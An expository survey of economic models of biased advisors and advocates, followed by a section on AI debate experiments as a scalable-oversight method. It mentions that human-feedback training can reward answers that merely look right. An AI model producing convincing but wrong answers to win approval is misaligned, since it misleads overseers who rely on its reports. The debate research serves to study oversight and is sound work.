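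For a much larger bias, the best rule often has no gap and only caps decisions at a level below the option the official initially favours. When learning takes a lot of effort, the best set of allowed decisions can also include one isolated option that both sides consider too high whatever the truth is. The official will choose it only if he learns that the right decision is very high, so allowing it gives him a little more reason to find out.

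### A minister who is less sure than the president

A gap in the permitted options works because an uninformed agent would otherwise choose a safe compromise. Many decisions have no compromise to forbid. In *Optimally Biased Expertise*, for example, the president chooses between two policies. The best minister for her leans the same way as she does, but less strongly, because his prior beliefs affect what he investigates.

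In the model, the cost of an investigation is proportional to how much it is expected to reduce the minister's uncertainty. Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is highest when he considers both policies equally likely to be right. Because of this cost, he makes some mistakes, and he guards most carefully against the ones he thinks most likely to arise. If he favours the first policy, his investigation will rarely lead him to reject it when it is right, but he accepts a greater risk of choosing it when it is wrong. This pattern, called confirmatory learning, is a rational use of limited attention given his beliefs.

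The table applies the model's formulas to the president who is 70 per cent sure of the first policy. A right choice is again worth 1, and the cost of information, λ (lambda), is about 0.72.

| Minister's confidence in the first policy | Right choices when the first policy is right | Right choices when the second is right | Right choices overall, as the president sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
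| 70% (ally) | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 44% | 95% | 60% |

The minister who is 90 per cent sure doesn't investigate at all. The ally does, but he misses more than half of the cases in which the second policy is right. The undecided minister learns more, but he makes too many mistakes about the policy that the president thinks more likely to be right. In this model, the ally and the undecided minister are always equally useful to her if both investigate, and the best minister is between them. If she is p sure of the first policy, his confidence in it should be

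√p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

That is 60 per cent if she is 70 per cent sure and 75 per cent if she is 90 per cent sure. The minister who is 30 per cent sure learns as much as the ally, but he looks for the wrong things, and she would do better to adopt the first policy without any investigation.

The formula does not depend on the cost of information. If information is expensive, the best minister may not investigate at all, while an undecided one still would. The president should still avoid the undecided minister, because his different outlook would hurt her more than his information would help. At the cost used in the table, no minister can help her once she is more than 94 per cent sure.

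She could get the same decisions from an ally by paying him a bonus for choosing the second policy, but she would have to fund the bonus. Restricting his choice, as in Ball and Gao's model, would not help, because forbidding his favourite policy would make him choose the other one even when it is wrong.

### Officials who care about their clients

Tax inspectors, nurses and police officers rarely earn more for making better decisions, so how hard they work depends partly on what they care about. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that such officials should be biased towards their clients in some agencies and against them in others. Clients here include suspects and taxpayers as well as patients.

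An earlier draft, *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), sets out the model. An official decides whether a client should get a benefit, such as a welfare payment or release from custody. Working harder makes the decision more accurate. Clients can complain, and an overseer investigates some decisions and corrects any mistakes that come to light. The official's attitude matters because accuracy affects the client's welfare by an amount proportional to

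β₁(1 − ρ₁) + β₀(1 − ρ₀).

Here β₁ is what a deserving client gains from getting the benefit, and β₀ is what an undeserving client gains from being refused it, which is negative if he wants it anyway. The overseer corrects a wrongful refusal with probability ρ₁ and a wrongful award with probability ρ₀. If the sum is positive, clients gain from accuracy, so an official who sympathises with them works hardest. If it is negative, careful decisions hurt clients on average, so an official who is hostile to them works hardest.

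Suppose a welfare payment is worth 10 to a deserving applicant and 8 to an undeserving one. If nobody corrects mistakes, the difference is 10 − 8 = 2, and because it is positive, the agency wants sympathetic officials. Now suppose applicants complain about wrongful refusals and get half of them reversed, while the overseer finds only a tenth of wrongful awards. Multiplying each value by the share of mistakes left uncorrected gives 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, so the agency wants hostile officials. Applicants can now tolerate careless officials, because they can often reverse the mistakes that hurt them and usually keep the ones that help them.

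| Decision | What clients want | Useful attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery, social work | Help that suits their needs | Sympathetic |
| Tax audits, arrests | To be left alone, especially if guilty | Hostile |
| Medical tests | Tests in any case, but more if they are ill | Sympathetic, since patients rarely spot mistakes |
| Visas, welfare payments | Approval in any case, but more if they deserve it | Less sympathetic, since the undeserving also gain a lot |

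In this model, the agency wants the most sympathetic official it can find if sympathy is useful, and the most hostile if hostility is useful. This is because the model assumes that the overseer sees what the official found, so a biased official cannot recommend anything his findings don't support, and his bias affects only his effort. A real tax inspector who hated taxpayers might also exaggerate the evidence against them, and an agency would have to weigh this against his extra work.

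The draft cites studies of officials' attitudes that fit the theory. In a 1964 survey, 83 per cent of social workers considered service to clients important, while only 9 per cent mentioned obligations to taxpayers. Studies of the police, mostly based on observation rather than statistics, describe officers as suspicious of the public. There is less evidence that these attitudes improve the work, although John Brehm and Scott Gates found that social workers who valued helping others were more willing to do unpleasant tasks, such as taking paperwork home. The draft acknowledges that the job may also create these attitudes.

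Agencies often can't tell what applicants care about, and Prendergast found that such jobs tend to attract both the people best suited to them and the people worst suited. Suppose a welfare office wants strict officials. Strict people apply because they want to keep out undeserving claimants. Very sympathetic people also apply, because they can help claimants by checking less carefully than the person who would otherwise get the job, and they care enough to risk dismissal. People with moderate views have less reason to apply.

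This split arises only in jobs that people feel strongly about and that leave them some discretion, so, according to the draft, it is unlikely in an office that issues driving licences. If pay is high enough, everyone applies and the split disappears. But a smaller rise in pay can reduce average effort by attracting more people who don't care about doing the job well.

### When delegation weakens effort

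The best amount of bias in these models depends on how much harm it can do once the agent has learned something. Ball and Gao's official adds his bias to every budget he sets, so it has to be small. The minister's bias affects only which mistakes he guards against, so he can differ from the president by ten percentage points or more. Prendergast's official can act on his bias only through how hard he works, so his bias has no upper limit.

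The direction of bias that helps the decision-maker also varies. Ball and Gao's official could just as well want less than the decision-maker, because the decision-maker could reverse the rule. The minister has to lean the same way as the president, and the right attitude for Prendergast's official depends on what his clients want.

In Che and Kartik's model, by contrast, the decision-maker benefits from disagreement only if she makes the decision herself. The colleague in the homework example searches less if he can set homework at his preferred 80 minutes without finding a study.

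Ball and Gao's decision-maker avoids this problem by restricting what an ignorant agent can do. The head teacher could try the same by letting her colleague set the homework but forbidding anything between 60 and 100 minutes. If he found nothing, he would again be 20 minutes away from what he wanted. His chance of finding a study would be about 45 per cent, compared with 29 per cent if he could set whatever he liked and 47 per cent if she kept the decision and saw whatever he found. But the rule would stop him from setting 80 minutes when a study supported it. By her own beliefs, she would be slightly better off than with no advisor, and much worse off than if she kept the decision.

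Delegation does not reduce the minister's effort. He investigates to find out which policy he should choose, and the president is willing to follow his recommendation, so he has the same reason to investigate whether he decides or advises. Delegation also removes the risk that she will ignore his advice and that he will therefore not investigate. But *Optimally Biased Expertise* notes that this result depends on every choice being simply right or wrong. If the president were setting a budget, she would want to adjust any figure he recommended, so advice would no longer be equivalent to delegation.

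## Two advisors with opposed biases: committees and advocates

An advisor who would be useless alone can be valuable alongside one with the opposite bias, because each has a reason to contradict the other's lies. In Crawford and Sobel's budget example, an official who wants a budget that is too high by a quarter of the scale conveys nothing when heard alone. The same is true of an official who wants one too low by that amount. If the decision-maker hears both, she can in theory learn the right budget exactly.

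### Committees with members on both sides

Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used this idea in the late 1980s to explain why legislatures rely on committees whose members have strong views. Most legislators know little about what a bill will do, but committee members know more. A legislature that hears from members on both sides may learn enough to make up for their biases. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017) puts the 1989 version of this theory into the same form as Crawford and Sobel's model.

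Two committee members know the right budget, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One wants a budget b higher than the legislature does, and the other wants one b lower. They report at the same time, and then the legislature sets the budget. Gilligan and Krehbiel assume that the legislature follows the reports if they agree, and otherwise ignores both and sets 0.5, the best choice without advice.

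Suppose b is 0.1 and the right budget is 0.80. The member who wants less would like 0.70. If he tells the truth, he gets 0.80, and if he contradicts his colleague, he gets 0.50, which is further from what he wants. So he tells the truth. But if the right budget is 0.60, he wants 0.50, and he can get exactly that by picking a quarrel. The legislature therefore learns the right budget only when it is at least 2b away from the middle of the scale. Its average squared error is

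16b³/3,

which is about 0.005 when b is 0.1, compared with 0.031 if it hears only one member. When b reaches 0.25, the uninformative range covers the whole scale and the second member is no help.

Krishna and Morgan showed in 2001 that the legislature can do better by responding to disagreement less crudely. If the reports differ, it knows that someone has lied but not who. Suppose b is 0.1, the member who wants more reports 0.60, and the one who wants less reports 0.50. If the second member is lying, the right budget is 0.60, and he gains only from a budget between 0.40 and 0.60. If the first is lying, the right budget is 0.50, and he gains only from a budget between 0.50 and 0.70. A budget of 0.80 is outside both ranges, so either liar would have done better by telling the truth. The two ranges together never cover more than 4b of the scale, so the legislature can always find a budget outside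 both if b is no more than 0.25. Neither member then has a reason to lie, and the legislature learns the right budget every time.

Under this solution, the legislature sets 0.80 after hearing 0.50 and 0.60, so it must believe that the right budget is higher than either member says. The theory allows this belief because the two reports never differ if everyone behaves as predicted, so nothing determines what the legislature should believe when they do. But a real legislature would probably choose a budget between the two reports.

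Two members with the same bias can also keep each other honest if they report at the same time. If both want more than the right budget, the legislature can follow the lower report. Neither gains by exaggerating alone, because the legislature would then follow the other's honest report. But they could both gain by agreeing beforehand to exaggerate. Opposed members cannot make such a deal, since any change from the right budget that benefits one of them harms the other.

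### When one speaks after the other

The direction of the second advisor's bias matters more if he hears the first advisor before speaking. In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn. She always gains from consulting both if their biases are opposed, but if they are biased in the same direction, she never does better than by consulting only the better one.

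A second expert who shares the first expert's bias is no check on him, because he can back up the first's exaggerations, whereas an expert with the opposite bias would rather object to them. Experts with opposite biases are also credible about different things, since each is most credible when he speaks against his own bias.

Suppose again that both biases are 0.1. The first expert says only whether the right budget is in the bottom fifth of the scale, and the second says only whether it is in the top fifth. The decision-maker then sets the budget at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. If the right budget is 0.15, the first expert would like 0.25. He admits that the right budget is low because 0.1 is closer to what he wants than the 0.5 he would get by denying it. The second expert is honest at the other end of the scale for the same reason. The decision-maker's average squared error is 0.019, compared with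 0.031 with either expert alone. Each expert's surprising recommendation is credible, and it is useful here because the decision-maker would otherwise set a budget in the middle.

She still cannot learn the exact budget if each expert speaks only once. Suppose she follows the first expert's figure unless the second objects, in which case she subtracts 0.2. This rule deters small exaggerations but rewards large ones. If the right budget is 0.40 and the first expert says 0.45, the second will object, and the first will get 0.25, when the truth would have got him 0.40. If he says 0.70, the second will still object, but the first will get the 0.50 he wanted. Krishna and Morgan prove that no rule she would be willing to follow fully reveals what the experts know, although a longer debate in which they can rebut each other may do so.

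The decision-maker's preference for opposed experts also depends on her being unable to commit in advance. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, she can commit to an "element of surprise". She then prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite biases, and a second expert can help her even if he is more biased than the first.

### Several issues and imperfect knowledge

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal everything they know, however biased they are, if the decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a minister must set both the size of a building programme and the strictness of its safety rules. One expert always wants a larger programme than she does but agrees with her about safety, while the other always wants stricter rules but agrees with her about size. She can ask each expert only about the issue on which that expert agrees with her, so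 neither has a reason to lie.

Most biases aren't so neatly separated, but the same method works if she can find, for each expert, a mixture of the two issues on which that expert wants what she wants. This requires the experts' biases to point in different directions, but not opposite ones. If one expert wants a larger programme and the other wants a smaller one, she can trust both about safety but neither about size.

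All these results assume that the experts know the truth exactly. If they don't, two honest experts will often disagree, so the decision-maker can no longer treat disagreement as proof of a lie. Valsecchi reports that Battaglini found in 2004 that experts with imperfect information cannot reveal everything they know, however many experts or issues there are. In David Austen-Smith's 1993 model, where each expert has only a rough indication of the truth, it makes little difference whether two experts have similar or opposing biases.

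Experts may still choose to make their reports comparable. In Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021), *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, two experts with the same aims decide what to investigate before they report. In one outcome, they run the same test and report its result honestly, because the decision-maker would notice if their reports differed. This benefits the experts too, because she would not have believed either of them alone.

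### The committee experiment

Battaglini and colleagues tested the committee theory with 320 students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a number between 0 and 100 and showed it only to the committee members. Each member reported a number, and then the player acting as the legislature chose a number. Everyone earned more the closer this choice was to the number they wanted. Each member wanted a number 10 or 20 above or below the true one.

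Some groups had one member and others had two with opposed biases. In a third arrangement, the *closed rule*, the legislature had to choose between one member's proposed number and a status quo of 50, and the other member could only comment. Gilligan and Krehbiel had argued that a legislature might want to restrict itself this way because the proposer gets a policy he likes better, so he has more reason to let it reflect what he knows.

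The table shows the legislature's typical error, which is the square root of its average squared error. Without any advice, this error would be about 29. The predictions for two members come from Gilligan and Krehbiel.

| Arrangement | Bias of 10: predicted | Bias of 10: observed | Bias of 20: predicted | Bias of 20: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 17.6 | 11.6 | 24.7 | 19.6 |
| Two opposed members | 7.3 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 17.5 |
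| Two opposed members, closed rule | 8.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 19.2 |

Two opposed members did better than one at both levels of bias, but neither difference was statistically significant. The tests compared only four groups of players in each arrangement, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. The results do suggest that the benefit is smaller than the theory predicts.

Battaglini and colleagues attribute this partly to a *confusion effect*. Legislatures that heard conflicting reports sometimes ignored both and chose 50. With a bias of 20, 11 per cent of choices were within half a point of 50, although the true number was that close to 50 in only 0.5 per cent of rounds. Legislatures that heard from only one member chose 50 less often. But Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory predicts much more confusion than this, with legislatures choosing 50 whenever the true number is between 10 and 90.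 A bigger reason, judging by the table, is that single members were far more informative than predicted, which left less for a second member to add.

The experiment also gives little support to Krishna and Morgan's more optimistic solution, in which the legislature makes no errors and the size of the biases doesn't matter. Errors rose sharply when the bias increased from 10 to 20. Under the closed rule, proposers with a bias of 10 got exactly or almost exactly what they wanted in 60 per cent of rounds.

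A separate experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, three of the same researchers, had more encouraging results. In a simple decision with more than one dimension, people made better-informed choices with two advisors than with one. They may find it easier to ask each advisor about a different issue than to work out what a disagreement means.

### Paying for both sides of a case

Opposed advisors are more clearly useful when they can show evidence. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) studies people who can run any test they like, at no expense, to influence a decision-maker who sees the results. Each can add to what she learns but can't remove information the others reveal. If two of them have completely opposed interests, she will generally learn everything, because as long as she is uncertain, more information would help one side or the other. But with three or more interests,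 or only partial opposition, added competition can change which facts come out and sometimes leave her worse off.

Research usually takes effort, though, and somebody has to pay for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that an organisation can get both sides of a case researched more cheaply by hiring an advocate for each side than by hiring one neutral investigator. In the model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate it in *Sequential Advocacy*, the decision-maker can see the evidence, but she cannot write a contract that depends on it or on effort, because a court could not verify either, so she can only make pay depend on the decision.

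Suppose a council can raise a speed limit, lower it or leave it alone. It can look for evidence in favour of raising the limit and for evidence in favour of lowering it. Each search takes effort worth 1 and succeeds with probability 0.3. The council changes the limit if it has evidence for only one side, and leaves it alone if it has evidence for both or neither.

If the council hires one investigator, it has to pay him for a change in either direction, because he can get the limit left alone by doing nothing. Call this payment w. If he researches one side, the limit changes 30 per cent of the time. If he researches both, it changes only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points because it sometimes cancels what the first one found. He will do both searches only if

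0.42w − 2 ≥ 0.3w − 1,

so w must be at least 8.33. His expected pay is 0.42 × 8.33, or 3.5, for effort worth 2.

Now suppose the council hires two advocates and pays each only if his side wins. An advocate who searches wins when he succeeds and his opponent fails, which happens 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of the time. If he doesn't search, he never wins. So a payment of 4.76 is just enough to make him search, and his expected pay is 1. Together the advocates cost the council 2, which just covers their effort.

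Getting a neutral investigator to do both searches becomes harder as each search becomes more likely to succeed. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second search would not make a change any more likely, so no payment for a change could persuade him to do both. Even in the original example, the council can't get both searches from him if he sees the result of the first before starting the second. To keep him working after he finds a case for raising the limit, the council would have to pay him more for leaving the limit alone than for raising it, but then he would do better not to look for that case at all.

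Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates don't need an opinion about speed limits, because their pay gives them a reason to argue for one side. Someone who already cares about the outcome should be even cheaper to hire. If an advocate would value a victory at 2 for his own reasons, the council could pay him 2.76 for winning instead of 4.76, and his expected pay would fall from 1 to 0.58. In the more general model of *Partisan Advocates*, partisan agents also cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. The paper also extends Dewatripont and Tirole's approach to contracts that reward the information itself. Che and Kartik's advisor also worked harder because he disagreed, but the decision-maker in their model couldn't pay for effort.

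### What advocacy costs

Dewatripont and Tirole allow for an advocate hiding any evidence he finds for the other side if he can, which leaves the council dependent on his opponent finding the same evidence. But a neutral investigator who is paid when the council makes a change can also gain by hiding evidence. In the speed-limit example, he finds evidence for both sides 9 per cent of the time, and in those cases he is paid only if he hides the evidence for one side. With two advocates, each side has someone who wants to show the evidence for it.

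Advocates may also duplicate each other's work. In the example, the two sides require separate searches. Suppose instead that all the evidence is in one set of accident records, and reading them takes effort worth 1. One investigator would read them for an expected payment of 1, but two advocates would both have to read them, at a total cost of 2.

Another problem arises when the advocates differ in skill. Suppose each side has a 50 per cent chance of having a good case, and a skilled advocate finds an existing case 60 per cent of the time, so that each advocate succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as in the example. If only the advocate for raising the limit produces evidence, there is a 29 per cent chance that his opponent has missed a good case. If the opponent would find an existing case only 20 per cent of the time, that chance rises to 44 per cent. The council can allow for this if it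 knows how skilled the advocates are, but it still won't have the evidence that the weaker one missed. A neutral investigator would at least apply the same skill to both sides.

Beniers and colleagues found another cost that arises when searching takes time. Suppose two skilled advocates can each search for two periods, with effort worth 1 per period. If one finds evidence in the first period, the other can no longer win and can only hope that the limit stays unchanged. The council must therefore pay him for that outcome too, even though the limit might stay unchanged if he did nothing. Each advocate's expected pay rises to 5.8, for effort worth 1.7 on average.

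The council can avoid much of this expense if the advocates take turns. The second advocate then knows what the first has found, so the council can pay him for blocking a change if there is a case to answer and for winning a change if there isn't. If each searches for one period, they again cost only 2, but they research neither side as thoroughly. If each searches for two periods, the council pays each 0.75 more than his effort is worth, instead of 4.1 more, but the decision takes twice as long. Beniers and colleagues compare this with government budgets, where ministries first argue for spending and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

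When there are only two options, the advisor who opposes the decision-maker's default should probably look for evidence first. Beniers and colleagues describe a 1995 model by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner in which a firm leans towards expanding its existing production. The sales department, which wants a new product, looks for evidence first. The production department looks only if the sales department finds some, since otherwise the firm will expand production anyway. The firm therefore relies mainly on the sales department for evidence and needs the production department only as a check on it.

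### When an ally spoils an expert's honesty

A second advisor can also do harm. Migrow and colleagues found that a leader may have to drop an ally to keep a better-informed but more biased expert honest, because the expert is more tempted to lie when his report has less influence on her decision.

Suppose the right budget for a programme equals the share of participants it helps, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The leader has seen the result for one participant, and the expert has seen the result for another. If the leader knows the results for k participants, s of whom were helped, her best estimate of the share is (s + 1)/(k + 2).

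Suppose the expert saw two participants and both failed. If he tells the truth, she sets the budget at 0.25, and if he lies, she sets it at 0.50. An expert who wants 0.12 more than the right budget would like 0.37, which is slightly closer to 0.25 than to 0.50, so he tells the truth. Now suppose she also consults an ally, who has seen a third participant and reports another failure. If the expert tells the truth, she sets the budget at 0.20, and if he lies, she sets it at 0.40. He would now like 0.32, which is closer to 0.40, so he prefers to lie.

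The expert is honest when advising alone if his bias is no more than 1/8. The limit falls to 1/10 when an equally well-informed ally also advises. The table is for a less competent ally who has a bias of 0.05 and misreads his participant's result one time in ten. It leaves out the expense of consulting each advisor and assumes that each one either tells the truth or says nothing useful.

| Expert's bias | Leader's best choice | Average squared error |
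|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.110 | Both | 0.037 |
| 0.110 to 0.125 | Expert only | 0.042 |
| Above 0.125 | Ally only | 0.047 |

The leader's average squared error would be 0.056 if she consulted nobody. In the middle row, adding the ally would leave her worse off if it made the expert's reports worthless, because she would have only the ally's poorer information. Migrow and colleagues also consider advisors who sometimes lie. The ally can then make his reports vague enough for the expert to stay honest, so the leader may keep both for a little longer, but the order of her choices is the same.

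In this model, it doesn't matter whether the ally and the expert lean the same way or opposite ways. They have seen different participants, so neither can tell whether the other is lying, and a disagreement between them isn't evidence of dishonesty. In Krishna and Morgan's model, opposed experts help because they know the same facts and can contradict each other. Migrow and colleagues suspect that a second advisor would also help if advisors cared about their reputations and the leader could compare what they said.

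Their historical examples are suggestive at best. Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, despite their differences over Iraq, as a leader would in the first two rows of the table. Boris Johnson relied on Dominic Cummings, an ally in the Brexit campaign, and Migrow and colleagues argue that this discouraged others from giving honest advice. But they also describe Cummings as combative and say he dismissed a colleague's advisor, so people may have kept quiet out of fear, whereas in the model the expert stops being honest only because his report now has less effect.

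### An expert whose bias is unknown

Leaders have to make their views public to win elections, but career officials usually keep theirs private. Migrow and colleagues therefore also consider an expert whose views may be as close to the leader's as her ally's are, or much more biased.

Suppose the expert's bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.20. If the leader knew it was 0.20, she would consult only the ally. Since she doesn't know, consulting both lowers her average squared error from 0.047 to 0.044. An expert with the larger bias will say that his participant was helped, whatever he saw, so a report of success is weak evidence. But a report of failure can only come from an honest expert, so she can believe it completely.

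Uncertainty about the biases makes her more willing to keep the expert. If his larger possible bias were 0.50 instead of 0.20, she would still consult him, because she already treats that version of him as uninformative. But uncertainty can also lead her to dismiss him because the ally has become more biased, which never happens when she knows both biases.

Her choice also changes as she learns about the expert. Suppose his larger possible bias is 0.12, which is small enough for him to be honest when she consults him alone, but not when she also consults the ally. If she thinks he is probably biased, she should consult only him. Once she is about 70 per cent sure that he shares her ally's views, she should consult the ally as well. She then loses the expert's honest advice if he turns out to be biased, but the ally's information is worth that risk because he is unlikely to be.

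Migrow and colleagues see this pattern in South Korea. In 2018, President Moon Jae-in appointed Hong Nam-ki, a career official who had served governments of both parties, as finance minister. Once Hong had shown that he would follow the government's direction, Moon also appointed Kim Sang-jo, a progressive academic, as his chief policy secretary. The timing fits the model, but Moon may have wanted Kim for other reasons, such as reassuring his supporters.

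## AI systems arguing against each other before a weaker judge

People increasingly take advice from AI systems on questions they could not answer themselves, such as whether a long computer program works. Developers also struggle to judge such answers when they train these systems. In a common method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give highly rated ones. If the raters can't spot a mistake, the training rewards answers that merely look right. Researchers call the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisor *scalable oversight*.

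In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a solution. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI model judges which answer is right. Each system's only goal is to win, so their interests are completely opposed, like those of Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates. The proposal relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

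Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments, they make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts early reading tests in which debate beat consultancy when only the debaters had the text, because they could show the judge the relevant passages. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the text too.

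### Debates before human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested whether debate helps people who already have strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, for example that home-made cloth masks block airborne viruses less well than surgical masks.

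Each participant first said whether a claim was true, then had a three-round conversation with either two debaters or one consultant, and judged the claim again. All the advisors were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o and had relevant sources to cite. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
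| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 points. The 15.2-point figure for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract is debate's lead over consultancy, and about half of it arises because consultancy made these judges less accurate. Among sceptical judges, debate's lead was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

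Judges were poor at telling a right consultant from a wrong one. When a consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge changed it 75 per cent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 per cent of the time if the consultant was wrong. In a debate, judges also heard someone defend their first answer. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 9 per cent of debates and 23 per cent of consultancies.

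The researchers assigned each advisor a side, so the judge could learn only from the arguments and evidence. Calvert's argument does not explain this result, because it depends on recommendations that are surprising given an advisor's known leaning.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people each judged a single case on an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject. About half began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners have never existed. Each participant chose between two more specific statements, one of them true, before and after seeing the arguments. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played the debaters and the consultant.

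Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. Consultancy barely changed it, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the judges who saw debates started less accurate than random guessing, so they had more room to improve. With roughly 90 judges in each of these two conditions, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance. The experiment is stronger evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes than that it worked better than consultancy.

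Combining several people's judgements after they had read a debate seemed to help more. When Carro and colleagues let groups vote and gave confident members' votes more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

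Consultancy will look bad in experiments where the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, explain that this design lets researchers study right and wrong advisors equally well. But it also means a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. Many real AI systems are right much more often, so believing them can be a good strategy.

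Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Their judges ended up with the right answer 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If the consultant were right with probability q, and judges reacted in the same way, their accuracy would be

0.84q + 0.37(1 − q).

This reaches debate's 70 per cent when q is about 0.7. With a more reliable consultant, consultancy would beat debate, and judges would do even better by believing everything the consultant said.

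Researchers who use the even split can reply that oversight matters most when the system is wrong. If the system were nearly always right in a test, judges could score well by trusting it, and researchers would learn little about whether the judges could catch a mistake or a lie.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiment supports both sides. They gave 192 people difficult questions that an early version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. This made no difference to their overall accuracy, but it helped them on the questions the model had got wrong.

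Another response is to let the consultant choose its own answer, which researchers call *open consultancy*. Elasky and colleagues used this as their baseline. One AI model solves a problem and defends its solution, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The debate version adds a critic, a second copy of the stronger model, which can agree with the solution or attack it. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers the researchers could check automatically.

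The judges received a macro-F1 score from 0 to 100. This measure gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones, so a judge cannot get a high score by approving everything.

| Task | Model that proposed and criticised | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
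| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Still, in three of the five pairs, debate beat a consultant that had not been forced to defend a wrong answer. In those three, the judge approved a share of incorrect solutions that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower. Because the critic was free to agree, this is evidence for an independent check more than for opposition itself.

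A judge can also check a single advisor herself. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series of small checks justifies accepting an AI model's claim. In one example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. She can pick requirements at random and compare them with fixed records, so the model's skill at arguing doesn't matter. Thirty random checks will miss the problem 4 per cent of the time if a tenth of the requirements are broken, but 86 per cent of the time if only one in 200 is. The method also works only for claims that divide into parts a person can check reliably.

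### When the judge is an AI model

People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer during training, so developers would like AI models to do some of the judging. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

Neither condition held in the two pairs that showed no benefit. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done some checking of its own in 67 to 82 per cent of cases, depending on the format. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent, so a critic can lead a judge to check less for itself. But the two conditions always held or failed together, and with only five pairs the researchers could not tell how much each one mattered. Nearly all the benefit came from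 the critic's first message, so longer debates added little.

Carro and colleagues' results for AI judges were more mixed than their title suggests. When the judges started with their own opinions, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance, and lowered the accuracy of Google's small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

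Some of these models may have had little to learn, because the facts were probably in their training data. The best of them answered more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly before the debate. Carro and colleagues also started some judges with a false belief, but instructed them both to answer from that point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that kept its false belief may simply have been following the first instruction.

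Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were more accurate when they imitated particular people. After debates, GPT-4o was right 78.5 per cent of the time when given the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants, compared with 69.8 per cent without these descriptions. The participants themselves were right 70.1 per cent of the time.

### Assigned and genuine opposition

In most debate experiments, the debaters disagree only because someone has told them to. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four AI models 300 moral and other contested questions, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated these questions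 before a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If AI models usually believe the truth, this helps the judge, because the debater defending the false answer is at a disadvantage. But if both debaters share a false belief, the one arguing for the truth is at a disadvantage. The experiment could not show which happens more often, because its questions had no agreed answers.

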